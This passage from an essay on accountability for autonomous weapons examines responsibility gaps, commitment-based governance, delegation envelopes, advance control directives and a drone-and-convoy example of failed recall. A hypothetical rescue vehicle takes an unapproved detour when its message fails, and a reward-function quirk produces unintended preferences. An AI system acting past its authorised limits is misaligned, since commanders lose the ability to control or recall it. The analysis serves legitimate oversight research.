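Filler's more important reply is that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using a weapon, and has never required the weapon itself to have intentions. If commanders can't reliably understand how a system will behave in a given setting, they are not allowed to use it there, and those who authorise it anyway are to blame. On this view, any accountability gap comes from an institution's choice and not from the technology.

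This reply closes most of the responsibility gap. If the effects were foreseeable, the commander is responsible for them. If they were not, the commander is responsible for launching a weapon whose effects could not be foreseen, so the unpredictability that excuses people in Matthias's argument becomes a reason to blame them. But the duty to understand the weapon needs a standard for how much understanding is enough, and in September 2026 the experts in Geneva dropped predictability and reliability from their text.

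The reply also doesn't cover careful forecasts that turn out wrong, as with the commander who trusted good tests. Human soldiers make honest mistakes too, and often nobody is punished for them. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller (2023), concedes that human warfare already has an accountability gap but argues that people should not accept it as inevitable. It also argues that nobody can neatly compare the gap with and without autonomous weapons, because these weapons operate alongside crews, other platforms and decision-support software, which makes it hard to credit or blame the weapon alone. That is a fair warning against claiming either that autonomous weapons make accountability worse or that they make no difference.

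### States and developers

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, generally without anyone having to prove that an individual soldier had criminal intent. The dead farmer's government could demand compensation even if the brigade commander did nothing criminal. The "war torts" of Crootof's title refer to tort law, under which people owe compensation for harm whether or not they committed a crime. Of all the replies, state responsibility works best for an error that is no particular person's fault.

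It is hard to enforce. Few courts can hear a claim against a powerful state without that state's consent. The state also controls most of the evidence, and Pentagon officials, for example, planned to withhold the inquiry into the Minab strike. Compensation would also not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks relatives are owed the names of those responsible and their reasons. A state could provide both, but only if it investigates and publishes its findings.

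Developers are the remaining candidates. Seixas Nunes, in *Scapegoats!*, complains that some scholars make scapegoats of commanders and others of the weapons. He argues that designers and programmers should be considered potentially liable for war crimes that their systems commit. The case is clearest if a programmer deliberately builds a weapon to attack civilians. For ordinary mistakes, the problem of intent is even greater than for commanders, because the programmer does not know where the weapon will be used. A war crime must also be connected with an armed conflict, and the programmer may have finished the work before the conflict began.

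Civil claims against manufacturers avoid the question of criminal intent, but Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) found significant obstacles under both civil and criminal law. A manufacturer that disclosed a system's limits can also argue, as Sparrow allows, that the buyer took on the risk. Matthias has come to see the problem partly as one of corporate power. He told *The Irish Times* in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

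### Errors made years before a strike

Even if each of these people has duties, a fatal error may come from so many small contributions that no one person deserves much blame. Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* describes "temporal accountability collapse", a phrase it attributes to the law professor Laurie Blank. The software learns a mistaken classification during training, years before a strike. When someone dies, the death is hard to trace back to the original human mistake.

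The article's example is the American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Yemen, in which forces attacked people based on patterns in their behaviour, without having identified them. Some were targeted only because they were men of military age who lived in a particular town. If developers train a model on records of those strikes, it may learn to treat such men as fighters. The State of Palestine raised a similar danger in Geneva in 2023, according to JURIST. The analysts who labelled the old strikes, the engineers who reused the records, the testers who had no better data and the commander who trusted the tests would all have contributed to the error, and each could blame the others.

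Long delays between an error and a death also happen without AI. The database entry behind the Minab strike was years out of date, but a current photograph could have exposed the error. A trained network has no such entry to look up, so investigators would have to infer the error from the software's behavior and then work out which training examples had produced it.

Filler is less worried about tracing, because AI systems can record what information they used and which options they rejected, often more fully than soldiers remember. He also separates traceability from accountability, since a log may help to reconstruct how a system reached its output, but a person still has to answer for the harm. Logs are useful evidence about the day of the strike, but less useful for a training error unless the developers also recorded where their data came from and who approved it.

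Responsible Statecraft proposes mandatory disclosure of algorithms for reviews after a strike, independent investigations modeled on those in civil aviation, and a treaty that imposes liability for civilian harm caused by AI. Aviation is a sensible model because crashes can also result from design faults that are years old, and investigators look for causes without first having to find someone to blame. But such investigations would require governments to give outsiders access to secret systems, and the large military powers have shown little willingness to do that.

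Before they field a system, armies can also stop blame from spreading by naming an official who accepts its known errors for a particular use. Legal reviews come close to this. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether new weapons comply with the law. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a single review is not enough for AI, because both models and their uses can change after deployment. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators later adapted it for targeting. An official who had approved the video tool could fairly deny having approved a targeting system, so without a review of the new use, nobody would have approved it.

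## Commitments made before force is used

The brigade commander's order fixed a kind of target, an area and a period before anyone knew which guns, if any, the drones would find. On the commitment view, governance should focus on acts like this one.

No author seems to have set out the view in full. Its parts come from the philosophy of language and action, computer science, and Australian research on military command, and most of these authors don't use the word "commitment" for what they propose. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) is the closest in wording, but it is mainly about language models rather than military orders.

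### What a commitment contains

A commitment is an undertaking by an accountable person or body that fixes what they or their forces will do under stated conditions. Decisions, intentions, plans and orders are similar to commitments but not quite the same.

A commitment differs from a decision, an intention, a plan or an order because other people may rely on it and hold its maker to account. A decision is a choice, which a commander can make privately and drop an hour later without explaining it to anyone. An intention is a state of mind, although a "commander's intent" is a public statement that subordinates act on. A plan is a set of steps, and plans that the commander doesn't adopt commit nobody. An order tells someone else what to do. Many orders carry commitments, but a government can also commit itself to defend an ally years before it orders anyone to fight.

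A complete commitment to use force has six parts:

- **Content:** what the force will do, and to what kind of target.
- **Triggering conditions:** what has to happen before it acts.
- **Limits:** the area and the period in which the commitment holds.
- **Evidence:** how good the grounds must be for believing that the conditions are met.
- **Owner:** the person or body who answers for the commitment.
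- **Revocation:** who may or must withdraw it, on what grounds, by what means and how quickly.

A ship's captain might, for example, allow the missile defences to fire automatically (content) at objects that approach above a certain speed (trigger) within ten kilometres, until the ship has left a strait (limits). The radar must have tracked the object for several seconds before the system fires (evidence). The captain owns the commitment, and the officer on watch must switch the system to manual as soon as a friendly aircraft reports its approach (revocation). Armed forces already write down most of this in rules of engagement, target criteria and operating procedures, though rarely in one place.

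### Promises, orders and plans

The idea that words can bind people comes from speech-act theory. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that people use speech to do things as well as to describe them. Someone who says "I promise to pay you on Friday" makes a promise by saying it, and now owes the money. John Searle later classified such acts. Directives, such as orders and requests, are attempts to get the hearer to do something, while commissives, such as promises, bind the speaker. Both depend on the circumstances. A private who tells a general to attack has not given an order, because a private has no authority over generals.

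The drone order is a directive because it tells the operators to launch. On the commitment view, it also commits the commander to answering for whatever the drones do within the order's terms.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist, and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, applied the theory to organisations in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986). They described an organisation as a network of requests, promises and similar acts through which people coordinate their work. In their model of a simple exchange, one person makes a request and another promises to fulfil it, declines or makes a counter-offer. After a promise, the second person reports when the work is finished, and the first declares whether it is satisfactory. The first person can also withdraw the request, and the second can go back on the promise.

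Winograd and Flores denied that a computer can be a party to such an exchange. It can carry commitments, much as a letter does, but they belong to the people who write and use the program. Their model fits armies imperfectly, because a soldier can't decline an order the way a supplier can decline a request. But its treatment of withdrawal is useful, because many military orders make no provision for it.

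In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which is about the individual mind, Michael Bratman argues that intending to do something is a form of commitment and goes beyond wanting to do it. If you intend to take the morning train, you stop considering other ways to travel, buy a ticket, and turn down a breakfast that would clash with it. You can leave the details for later. The intention would be useless if you reconsidered it every few minutes, but it would be foolish to keep to it after hearing that the line had closed.

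Bratman's point also applies to weapons, though he was not writing about them. A drone that has lost contact with its operators reliably follows its plan and departs from it only in circumstances that someone anticipated and wrote into its instructions.

### The argument for governing commitments

Together, these ideas form an argument with three premises. Armed forces use force through commitments that people made earlier, machines act within those commitments, and people must answer for the commitments because machines cannot. The conclusion is that governance should address who may make these commitments, what they must contain and how someone can withdraw them.

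Armed forces set rules of engagement, no-strike lists and target criteria before anyone fires. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a paper on AI agents, observes that institutions in general delegate authority by ratifying rules instead of approving every action. *Designing Lethal Decisions*, from the Modern War Institute, argues that predetermined policy matters most in novel and ambiguous situations, because that is when a person's intuition is most likely to fail under stress.

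But novel situations are also the ones that the people who wrote the policy did not foresee. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) supports commitments made in advance, yet cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Soldiers also improvise. A patrol that is ambushed shoots back under standing rules on self-defence, but those rules determine very little of the fight that follows. If shooting back counts as carrying out a prior commitment, so does almost every use of force, and the claim is not very informative. It is much more informative when applied to a weapon that will be out of contact when it attacks, because nobody can improvise on its behalf.

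According to a proposal published by Breaking Defense (2026), traditional command and control assumes that humans make discrete decisions at identifiable moments, but speed, scale and machine adaptation can break this assumption. That is a problem for the decision view, which requires a human at one of those moments, and for the commitment view, which requires someone to have approved the terms at some point. If staff and software adjust the terms all day, it becomes hard to say who committed the force to what. *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) recommends spreading human influence over the whole life of a decision instead of concentrating authority at a single point. That would suit the commitment view only if someone were responsible for every change to the terms.

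Fenoglio gives the fullest argument that machines cannot answer for a commitment, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. On this account, undertaking a commitment means having a place in a practice in which other people can challenge what you do, sanction you and withdraw your entitlements. A language model can produce the sentence "I will stop if civilians appear", but it has no place in such a practice, and a more capable model would not have one either.

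Fenoglio accepts that no behaviour could meet the criterion and says this is deliberate, because the criterion concerns a social position and not an ability. A sceptic may object that no evidence could then count against the claim. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put a machine in that social position. *When Machines Make Promises They Don't Mean*, a Substack essay, imagines something similar, in which software agents declare commitments and build up a record of keeping them. An army could use such records to choose which drones to use and retire unreliable models, but the records would not give the family of a farmer killed by mistake anyone to question.

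People often don't answer for their decisions either, which is more damaging to the argument. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which discusses military cyber operations, describes a "temporal displacement" gap, in which the authorisation and the attack happen at different times, so a commander can disclaim knowledge of what the system did. Filler warns that leaders may use confidence scores and validation procedures as "moral insulation", so that they experience violence as technically authorised and not as their own act. A long written commitment could add to this insulation. A commander could sign 60 pages drafted by lawyers and engineers and later say, truthfully, that everyone had followed the procedure.

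*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) offers a legal reply based on negligence, which requires people to foresee the kind of harm that may occur, not the exact way it comes about. An AI agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and cannot be used as an excuse. The paper concludes that a responsible official could not authorise such an agent without measures that limit its authority and allow someone to revoke it. Blycha and colleagues have an interest in this conclusion, because they propose an architecture that would supply those measures, with a register linking each AI system to an identified legal person. Their reasoning also comes largely from civil law, so it would help more with compensation than with a criminal case against a commander. Still, it gives a reason to hold that whoever makes the commitment has a duty to provide a way to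 revoke the agent's authority.

Even if all three premises are true, a state could regulate commitments in detail and still require a human to approve each attack. The argument supports adding rules about what happens before an attack, but not dropping the rules about the attack itself. It also leaves the dignity argument unanswered, because a machine would still select the soldier to kill, however well the commander's order was drafted.

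### Content that nobody chose

The weakest premise is that machines act within people's commitments. Where a commitment is vague, a learning system's behavior may depend on its training rather than on anyone's choice.

Human subordinates also fill gaps in their orders, and mission command depends on it. But a captain who finds a bridge destroyed and looks for a ford has much the same training as the commander, knows why the convoy has to cross, and can explain the choice afterwards.

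In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) show how differently a neural network gets its content. They imagine a bank that uses a network to score its customers' credit. The programmers trained it on millions of old cases until its scores came close to those of human assessors. With other training data, the same program could have learned to identify people's political affiliation or favourite films. The drones' category of artillery likewise comes mostly from their training images, whatever the commander had in mind.

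The gap can also be in a machine's learned preferences. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant unless someone tells it otherwise. A quirk in its reward function (the score its training pushed it to maximise) makes it give more weight to familiar data, though the soldiers might think it had grown attached to the sergeant. Nobody ordered or forbade this behaviour. It is harmless in a supply vehicle, but an armed vehicle with the same quirk might guard the sergeant and leave the rest of the platoon exposed.

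The problem grows when commanders give orders in ordinary language. According to *The Controllability Trap* (2026), the AI agents now entering military service interpret goals stated in natural language, make multi-step plans, use software tools and coordinate with other agents. An agent told to "keep the road clear until dusk" must work out whether a parked lorry is an obstacle and, if so, what it is allowed to do about it.

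Suppliers can also fill gaps. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that human oversight becomes fragile if an outside company controls which options the software presents, what it refuses to do and what it does by default. For example, a commander may be choosing from three options that the company selected.

One remedy is to draw the boundary of the machine's authority explicitly. *Toward a Science of Intent* does this with what it calls a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an agent may take without asking. An action *a* belongs to the envelope *D* only if it meets four conditions at once:

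*D* = { *a* : σ(*a*) and ε(*a*) and π(*a*) and ι(*a*) }

Roughly, σ means that the action fits the meaning of the instruction, ε means that there is enough evidence for the action, π means that the agent has followed the required procedure, and ι means that the institution permits the action. The agent acts inside the envelope and must ask at the boundary. Outside the envelope, it must either refer the matter upwards or do nothing.

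In practice the agent often has to infer whether a condition holds from language, evidence or a model's judgement, so it can only estimate a probability. The paper therefore requires greater confidence for more severe actions. Suppose a drone may photograph a vehicle if it is at least 80% confident that all four conditions hold, but may attack only if it is at least 99% confident. If the conditions are independent and the drone is 95% confident of each, its confidence that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so it may photograph the vehicle but not attack it.

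Those percentages can mislead. Devitt notes that when a sensor reports 95% confidence that it sees an enemy truck, the figure measures how well the image fits the sensor's model, which may not match the world. An enemy could fool the sensor with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The machine would then wrongly calculate that it was still within its envelope.

The objection therefore holds when commanders give vague orders to systems that nobody has tested under similar conditions. In those cases the machine acts within a human commitment in name only. Supporters of the commitment view can reply that giving such orders breaches the commander's duty to foresee a weapon's effects. But to meet that duty, armies need the same evidence about predictability and reliability that supporters of the decision view ask for.

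### Meaningful human command

The closest to a worked-out version of this view is "meaningful human command", a deliberate variation on "meaningful human control". Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, introduced the term in 2023. She asks whether people can authorise a machine's actions in advance, by a kind of contract, when they cannot supervise it in real time. There may be too many machines to follow, as in a swarm, or the machine may act too fast, as in cyber defence. Supervision can also fail when a machine is too slow, as when an underwater drone on a long surveillance mission does so little for so long that its overseers stop paying attention.

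She proposes moving the thinking into simulations. Developers slow fast systems down and speed slow ones up so that a commander can work through their behaviour at a human pace with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. This produces an advance control directive, a document that governs what a system may do during a specified period when nobody can intervene. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes sent to disable a ship. She argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified, it ought to have a directive, but she does not claim that any particular one is justified.

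In her view, a signature makes the commander responsible only if the commander was free to refuse, knew the relevant facts and could reason about complicated hypothetical situations. A commander who just ticked boxes, or who received only information selected to suit another person's agenda, would not meet these conditions. This partly answers Filler's worry about insulation, though a court would need records of the planning to tell a careful commander from one who ticked boxes.

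Devitt took the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. These documents emerged in the 1970s, and she concedes that much evidence shows they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Illnesses change quickly, and few people can discuss every possible development in enough depth beforehand; war is no easier to predict. She replies that engineers can restrict a machine to functions that planners can foresee, and that the machine, unlike a person, cannot reconsider the agreement.

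That reply leaves out the doctors and relatives who read the directive when a patient's condition takes an unexpected turn and work out what the patient would have wanted. Nobody can do this for a drone that is out of contact. The patient is also accepting risks to their own body, while many of the people at risk from a weapon never agreed to that risk.

Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for a directive, and leaves the details to each country:

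1. A description of the system and its vulnerabilities.
2. The terrain, weather and other conditions it needs.
3. The missions and parameters that the directive authorises.
4. The legal and policy framework.
5. The commander's goals, values and attitude to risk.
6. Lines of responsibility among the manufacturer, the commander and subordinates.
7. Safety procedures.
8. The handling of damaged machines.
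9. Records for later review.

Most parts of a commitment have a place in the list, but revocation has no item of its own. The sixth item covers it only indirectly, by mentioning subordinates who work alongside the machine and may intervene "as appropriate". A drafter could put recall procedures under safety, but could also follow the list faithfully and leave them out.

Hepworth and colleagues use the same phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command. The human commander states an intent, the desired result and the acceptable risk, and the machine works out how to achieve it, possibly by splitting up the mission and delegating parts to other machines. Devitt expects orders to machines to be more detailed than orders to people, with many options worked out beforehand, while Hepworth and colleagues would give a machine orders closer to those a human subordinate gets. They accept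 that a machine cannot trust its commander in return, but think the commander's tested confidence in the machine can be enough.

The main illustration is a fictional rescue. A soldier lies unconscious after an attack. The threat from anti-aircraft weapons rules out a helicopter, so the commander decides to use a self-driving vehicle, and a medic loads the casualty into it. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly hidden under trees. The vehicle must put concealment before speed. It must report at once if it becomes too exposed, and notify the commander "with a recommendation" if a change of route adds more than 5% to the journey.

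On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected, so it slows down, which adds 2 to 3%. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about the detour partway through and approves it, and the casualty reaches the surgeons.

Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, the quality that mission command asks of a good subordinate. They also treat the 5% as a limit on the vehicle's authority, although the order required only a message. The commander told the vehicle to notify, but not whether it had to wait for an answer or what it should do if it could not reach anyone. Carrying on was sensible because a wounded man needed surgery. When contact is lost, it is usually safer for an ambulance to continue and for a weapon to stop, so an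 army would be making a serious mistake if it taught both machines the same lesson about initiative.

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh is more comfortable with weapons that nobody can call back, and in *Fire and Forget* he defends autonomous weapons on moral grounds, in war and in peace. He sees similarities between the structure of law and morality and that of automata, and adds that designers can keep human biases and failings out of machines. On this reasoning, it can be good that a weapon does not reconsider, because a soldier under fire may reconsider out of fear or hatred. But soldiers also reconsider because a family has come round the corner, and the law requires an attack to stop if the expected harm becomes excessive. Deterrent threats are a special case because a government may want to be unable to back down from them.

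### The drone order, part by part

The brigade commander's order looks fairly complete until one writes it out under the six headings:

| Part | What the order fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Attack self-propelled artillery | The maximum number of attacks |
| Triggering conditions | The software classifies an object as a self-propelled gun | What to do if civilians are close to the gun |
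| Limits | An area of 4 by 6 kilometres, for 40 minutes | Whether the time limit should be shorter if nobody can watch the area |
| Evidence | Camera images that match learned patterns | How close the match must be, and whether a second sensor must confirm it |
| Owner | The brigade commander | Who answers for known errors in the software |
| Revocation | The commander can recall the drones while the radio link works | Who must recall them, on what grounds, who can act if the commander is busy, and what happens without a link |

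At minute 25, a civilian convoy of cars and buses drives into the area. The software might mistake a bus for a gun, or it might correctly identify a gun beside the road and attack it as the buses pass. The commander judged before launch that civilian harm would not be excessive, but hardly any civilians were in the area then.

The order expires in 15 minutes. If the convoy drives at 30 kilometres an hour along the longer side of the area, it will take 12 minutes to cross and leave at minute 37. Refugees walking at 4 kilometres an hour would cover only one kilometre before the order expired. In either case, civilians are in danger for most or all of the remaining time.

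Suppose first that the radio link still works. A forward observer sees the convoy as it arrives but doesn't know about the drones, so he sends a routine report to his company. The company passes it to the battalion, the battalion to the brigade staff, and the staff to the commander, who is in a briefing. If each step takes three minutes, the commander hears of the convoy at minute 37, just as it leaves. The drone operator could have recalled the drones within seconds, but nobody told her about the convoy, and she believed only the commander could order a recall.

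The fault lies in the order, which does not specify who must revoke it or how. Nobody in this story has disobeyed an order or neglected a task. The commander has the authority to recall the drones but no way to learn in time that a recall is needed. The operator is able to recall them but thinks she lacks the authority, and the observer has the information but does not know that it matters to anyone.

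The law alone does not fill the gap. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions addresses several of its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Its clause on cancelling or suspending an attack, written in the passive voice, does not specify who must act. The commander still has that duty, but can act only on information that has reached headquarters.

The Modern War Institute describes a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority an autonomous system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. It calls this a problem of command, not technology. In the convoy case, the entire 12-minute delay comes from passing on a message, so a faster drone link would not shorten it.

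Now suppose the enemy starts jamming at minute 20. The drones can no longer receive a recall, so the speed of the report doesn't matter. Only something written into their instructions before launch could protect the convoy.

This order could have a short revocation term. Anyone who saw civilians in the area would report directly to the drone operator, who would recall the drones at once and tell the commander afterwards. If the drones lost contact for more than a minute, they would stop attacking and return. The recall would go out at about minute 26 if the link was working. If jamming began at minute 20, the drones would stop attacking at minute 21, before the convoy arrived.

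An enemy who learned of the term could end any attack by jamming, and the brigade may have chosen autonomous drones because it expected jamming. False reports of civilians would also make the drones return. The commander could instead split the mission into two launches of 20 minutes each. The first would end five minutes before the convoy arrived, whether or not anyone could reach the drones, and the commander would have to look at the area again before ordering the second. Splitting the mission would not protect a convoy that arrived at minute 10, but it would shorten the period in which nobody can correct a mistake.

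The obvious remedy on the decision view is to make the operator approve each target. Like the rule on lost contact, this would prevent attacks once the link was gone. While the link worked, requiring approval would protect the convoy only if the operator knew the convoy was there. A camera pointed at a gun may not show the buses coming round the bend half a kilometre away, so the observer's report would still have to reach her in time.

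## Why some scholars think AI makes human judgement matter more

In the convoy example, the brigade failed because the right information did not reach a person who could act on it in time. Some scholars of war expect such problems to grow as armies adopt AI. They argue that human judgement will matter more as software improves, and they reject the idea that machines will take over command, a prospect that Sparrow and Henschke partly welcome and Johnson fears.

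### Cheap prediction and valuable judgement

The best-known version of the argument comes from Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*. Avi Goldfarb studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay studies military technology. They had set out most of the steps in an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), which divides a decision into four parts:

1. Data is information about the world.
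2. Prediction fills in missing information from the data. It includes recognising a lorry in a photograph as well as forecasting where the lorry will go.
3. Judgement settles what the possible outcomes are worth, and therefore what to predict and what to do about it.
4. Action carries out the choice.

On this account, machine learning automates only prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay illustrate this with an umbrella in *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest. A program can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth the trouble of carrying an umbrella. If getting wet bothers you five times as much as carrying the umbrella, it is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. For a friend who minds getting wet only twice as much as carrying it, the threshold is 50%. If the forecast is 30%, you take your umbrella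 and your friend doesn't, and a better forecasting program could not determine how much either of you should mind getting wet.

The brigade's drones raise the same question with more at stake. Let *p* be the probability that a vehicle is an enemy gun, *B* the value of destroying a gun, and *H* the harm of destroying a civilian vehicle by mistake. On average, an attack does more good than harm only if

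*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, which means *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

A commander who considers the harm 20 times as great as the value needs the software to be more than 95% confident. If the commander considers it 100 times as great, the threshold rises to 99%. At 97% confidence, the drone should attack under the first weighting but not the second. Software can estimate *p*, but someone has to supply *B* and *H*, and the law prohibits some attacks regardless of the result.

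The economic part of the argument is about complements, which are goods that people use together. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. Similarly, when AI makes prediction easier, organisations make more predictions, and each one needs good data and someone to decide what to do with the result. Goldfarb and Lindsay see a precedent in guided munitions, which let smaller forces hit targets precisely, but armies then needed more elaborate headquarters to find the targets and coordinate the attacks.

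How far a machine can replace people depends on the task:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines can do the work, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, because a weapon may misidentify its target |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

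Goldfarb and Lindsay think that military operations tend to combine poor data with difficult judgement, which is where machines help least.

### Judging in advance or case by case

The argument has an important exception. If people can define precisely when to take an action, they can judge once and let a machine apply the result many times. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's medical example, some diagnoses lead straight to one treatment, so a developer can write the treatment into the software. But for diabetes or depression, the right treatment varies between patients, so a doctor has to consider each one.

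Goldfarb and Lindsay's idea of judging in advance is very close to the commitment view, although they speak only of judgement. A captain who lets missile defences fire at fast objects within ten kilometres has, in their sense, judged in advance. They add that such arrangements concentrate power at the top, because the commander sets the terms and nobody below has to decide. Where people cannot specify the terms beforehand, decisions move down to whoever receives the prediction.

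They expect the second situation to be more common in war. This is a problem for governing force mainly through terms set in advance, because an order can fix the area and the duration but not how to weigh every farmhouse. In their 2020 essay, they also recognise that people must notice when a change in the mission has made the data irrelevant, but they do not discuss who should then withdraw the machine's authority, or how.

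### Larger and more contested organisations

If judgement moves down the ranks, junior soldiers need more skill. Goldfarb and Lindsay draw on General Charles Krulak's idea of the "strategic corporal", a junior leader whose small decisions can have large political effects. They write that, with AI, the corporal must also be able to tell whether the data behind a prediction is reliable and to reprogram a system when something unforeseen happens.

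When AI makes human judgement matter more, more people have a say in each decision, including politicians, allies and technicians. They may delay each other or trade favours, and responsibility can spread so widely that nobody feels it. Enemies have a reason to make this worse, and can do so by feeding the software false data, adopting tactics it was not trained on, or presenting targets that divide an alliance on moral grounds. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect longer and less decisive wars, while others expect fast ones.

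Later events only partly support this. Maven let the 18th Airborne Corps work with a much smaller targeting staff and sped up the preparation of strikes on Iran. That looks more like a smaller, faster organisation. *The Machine Staff*, published in War on the Rocks, proposes shrinking the part of a headquarters that produces information and keeping most of the part that coordinates and is accountable for it. It warns that a headquarters with too few experts may break down under the strain of combat.

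The Minab strike fits the claim about data very well. Yet the Pentagon had already made deep cuts to its civilian-harm teams. Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument implies that judgement becomes more valuable, but not that armies will pay for more of it. The people who suffer from a lack of military judgement are often on the other side, so a government can spend too little on it for a long time without feeling the effects.

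### The institutions behind commercial AI

Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that AI's success in business is a poor guide to how it will perform in war. Commercial AI relies on stable institutions, such as shared technical standards, enforceable agreements and common expectations about behaviour. A ride-sharing company can automate routes and billing because it has standardised maps and records of many earlier trips, but it relies on the driver to handle crowded streets. War breaks out where such institutions are weak. Lindsay adds that when two sides fight, at least one has probably misjudged the other's power or interests, so surprise is part of what causes wars.

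He compares war with eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell drew up for tasks that suit machine learning:

1. Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs.
2. Large sets of examples exist, or people can create them.
3. Goals are clear, and feedback shows whether the system has met them.
4. The task needs no long chains of reasoning from common sense or background knowledge.
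5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision.
6. Some errors are tolerable.
7. The thing to be learned does not change quickly.
8. The task needs no special dexterity or mobility.

Lindsay finds that war makes all eight hard to meet. The sixth is the easiest, because commanders accept some mistakes, though not in a hostage rescue or with nuclear weapons. AI itself could make the seventh harder to meet. If it speeds up war, as many people expect, the situation will change faster and the AI will become less reliable.

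His historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a 1980s American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel because he thought nobody could write dependable software for it. The software would have had to tell warheads from decoys whose features nobody knew beforehand, and to work the first time. Armed forces normally fix software while they are using it. Parnas recalled that programmers flew out to ships by helicopter and that debugging notes were written on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would have left no time for such repairs.

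Lindsay expects AI to work for armies where a task resembles peacetime bureaucracy, as supply, personnel and much intelligence analysis do. The theory is hard to refute in this form, because whenever automation succeeds, he can reply that the task must have been well ordered. A fair test would require rating how well ordered a task is before anyone tries to automate it.

Lindsay wrote when ChatGPT was new, and the fourth of the eight conditions has lost much of its force because AI agents now carry out long series of steps. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, continuously scans intelligence systems and turns what it finds into options within seconds, though people still select the targets. The second and seventh conditions have held up better because they depend on how rare wars are and how quickly enemies adapt, which a better model cannot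 change.

### Inference from what has never happened

Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general*, go further than Goldfarb and Lindsay. They argue that AI will remain of limited use in tactical and strategic command, however much data or computing power it gets. They reason that machine learning relies on induction, which draws general conclusions from past cases, while command requires abduction. Abduction means working out the best explanation for something puzzling, including something without precedent.

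Suppose an enemy battalion stops using its radios. An officer might infer a retreat by induction, because battalions that went silent in earlier battles usually withdrew. An officer reasoning abductively looks for an explanation of both the silence and the boats a scout saw that morning, and suspects a night river crossing. This inference doesn't require an earlier case that combined the two facts.

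For Goldfarb and Lindsay, the usefulness of AI depends on the task, so better data could extend it. Hunter and Bowen deny that better data could extend it to command. Their argument depends on the claim that a system trained by induction can produce only inductive conclusions, which many computer scientists would question. People also learn from experience, yet they can form new explanations. An experiment could test whether a language model can suggest the river crossing.

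### Teams, technology firms and shared agency

In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), Anthony King, a professor of war studies, examines how armed forces have used AI and finds that it will not replace commanders or combatants. Its main use is to process data, which lets commanders see more of the battlefield, and sooner. According to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), the book draws on more than 120 interviews with insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel. King also rejects the popular idea of human-machine teaming if it puts machines on an equal footing with people.

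King is more concerned with the people who come with the software. A Doha Institute review of *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) reports that armed forces have begun to place civilian technologists in their command and operations centres. King calls this partnership a military-tech complex. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes changes that fit this account. In late 2024 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each made agreements that opened their models to American defence work. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, and four months later the US Army commissioned four Silicon Valley executives as lieutenant colonels.

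If King is right, some of the judgement that Goldfarb and Lindsay assign to soldiers is exercised by company staff, who decide what information the software displays and how to rank it. An army whose headquarters relies heavily on human judgement can therefore still not know whose judgement it is relying on.

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, doubts that anyone can neatly separate human work from machine work. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), she criticises the lists engineers have long used to divide tasks by whether people or machines do them better. These lists treat each side's strengths as fixed. But giving a task to a machine changes the person's work and creates new weaknesses, such as lapses of attention in someone who only watches a screen.

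Bode proposes the term distributed agency for the idea that the capacity to choose and act arises from the interaction between people and systems. Arrangements differ in how much room they leave for each. Software that only collects reports leaves an officer free to interpret them, but software that recommends a course of action has already ranked the options, so the officer's judgement starts from that ranking. Time pressure, too much data and automation bias can then further increase the machine's influence on the decision.

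Bode recommends that armed forces map where agency shifts towards the machine and decide which cases they can accept. This shift may matter less in data processing than in nominating targets. The mapping would be useful, but the word "agency" needs care, because a system can affect a decision without being able to answer for it. Bode notes that the law has to be addressed to people. She also warns of what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a process they hardly controlled.

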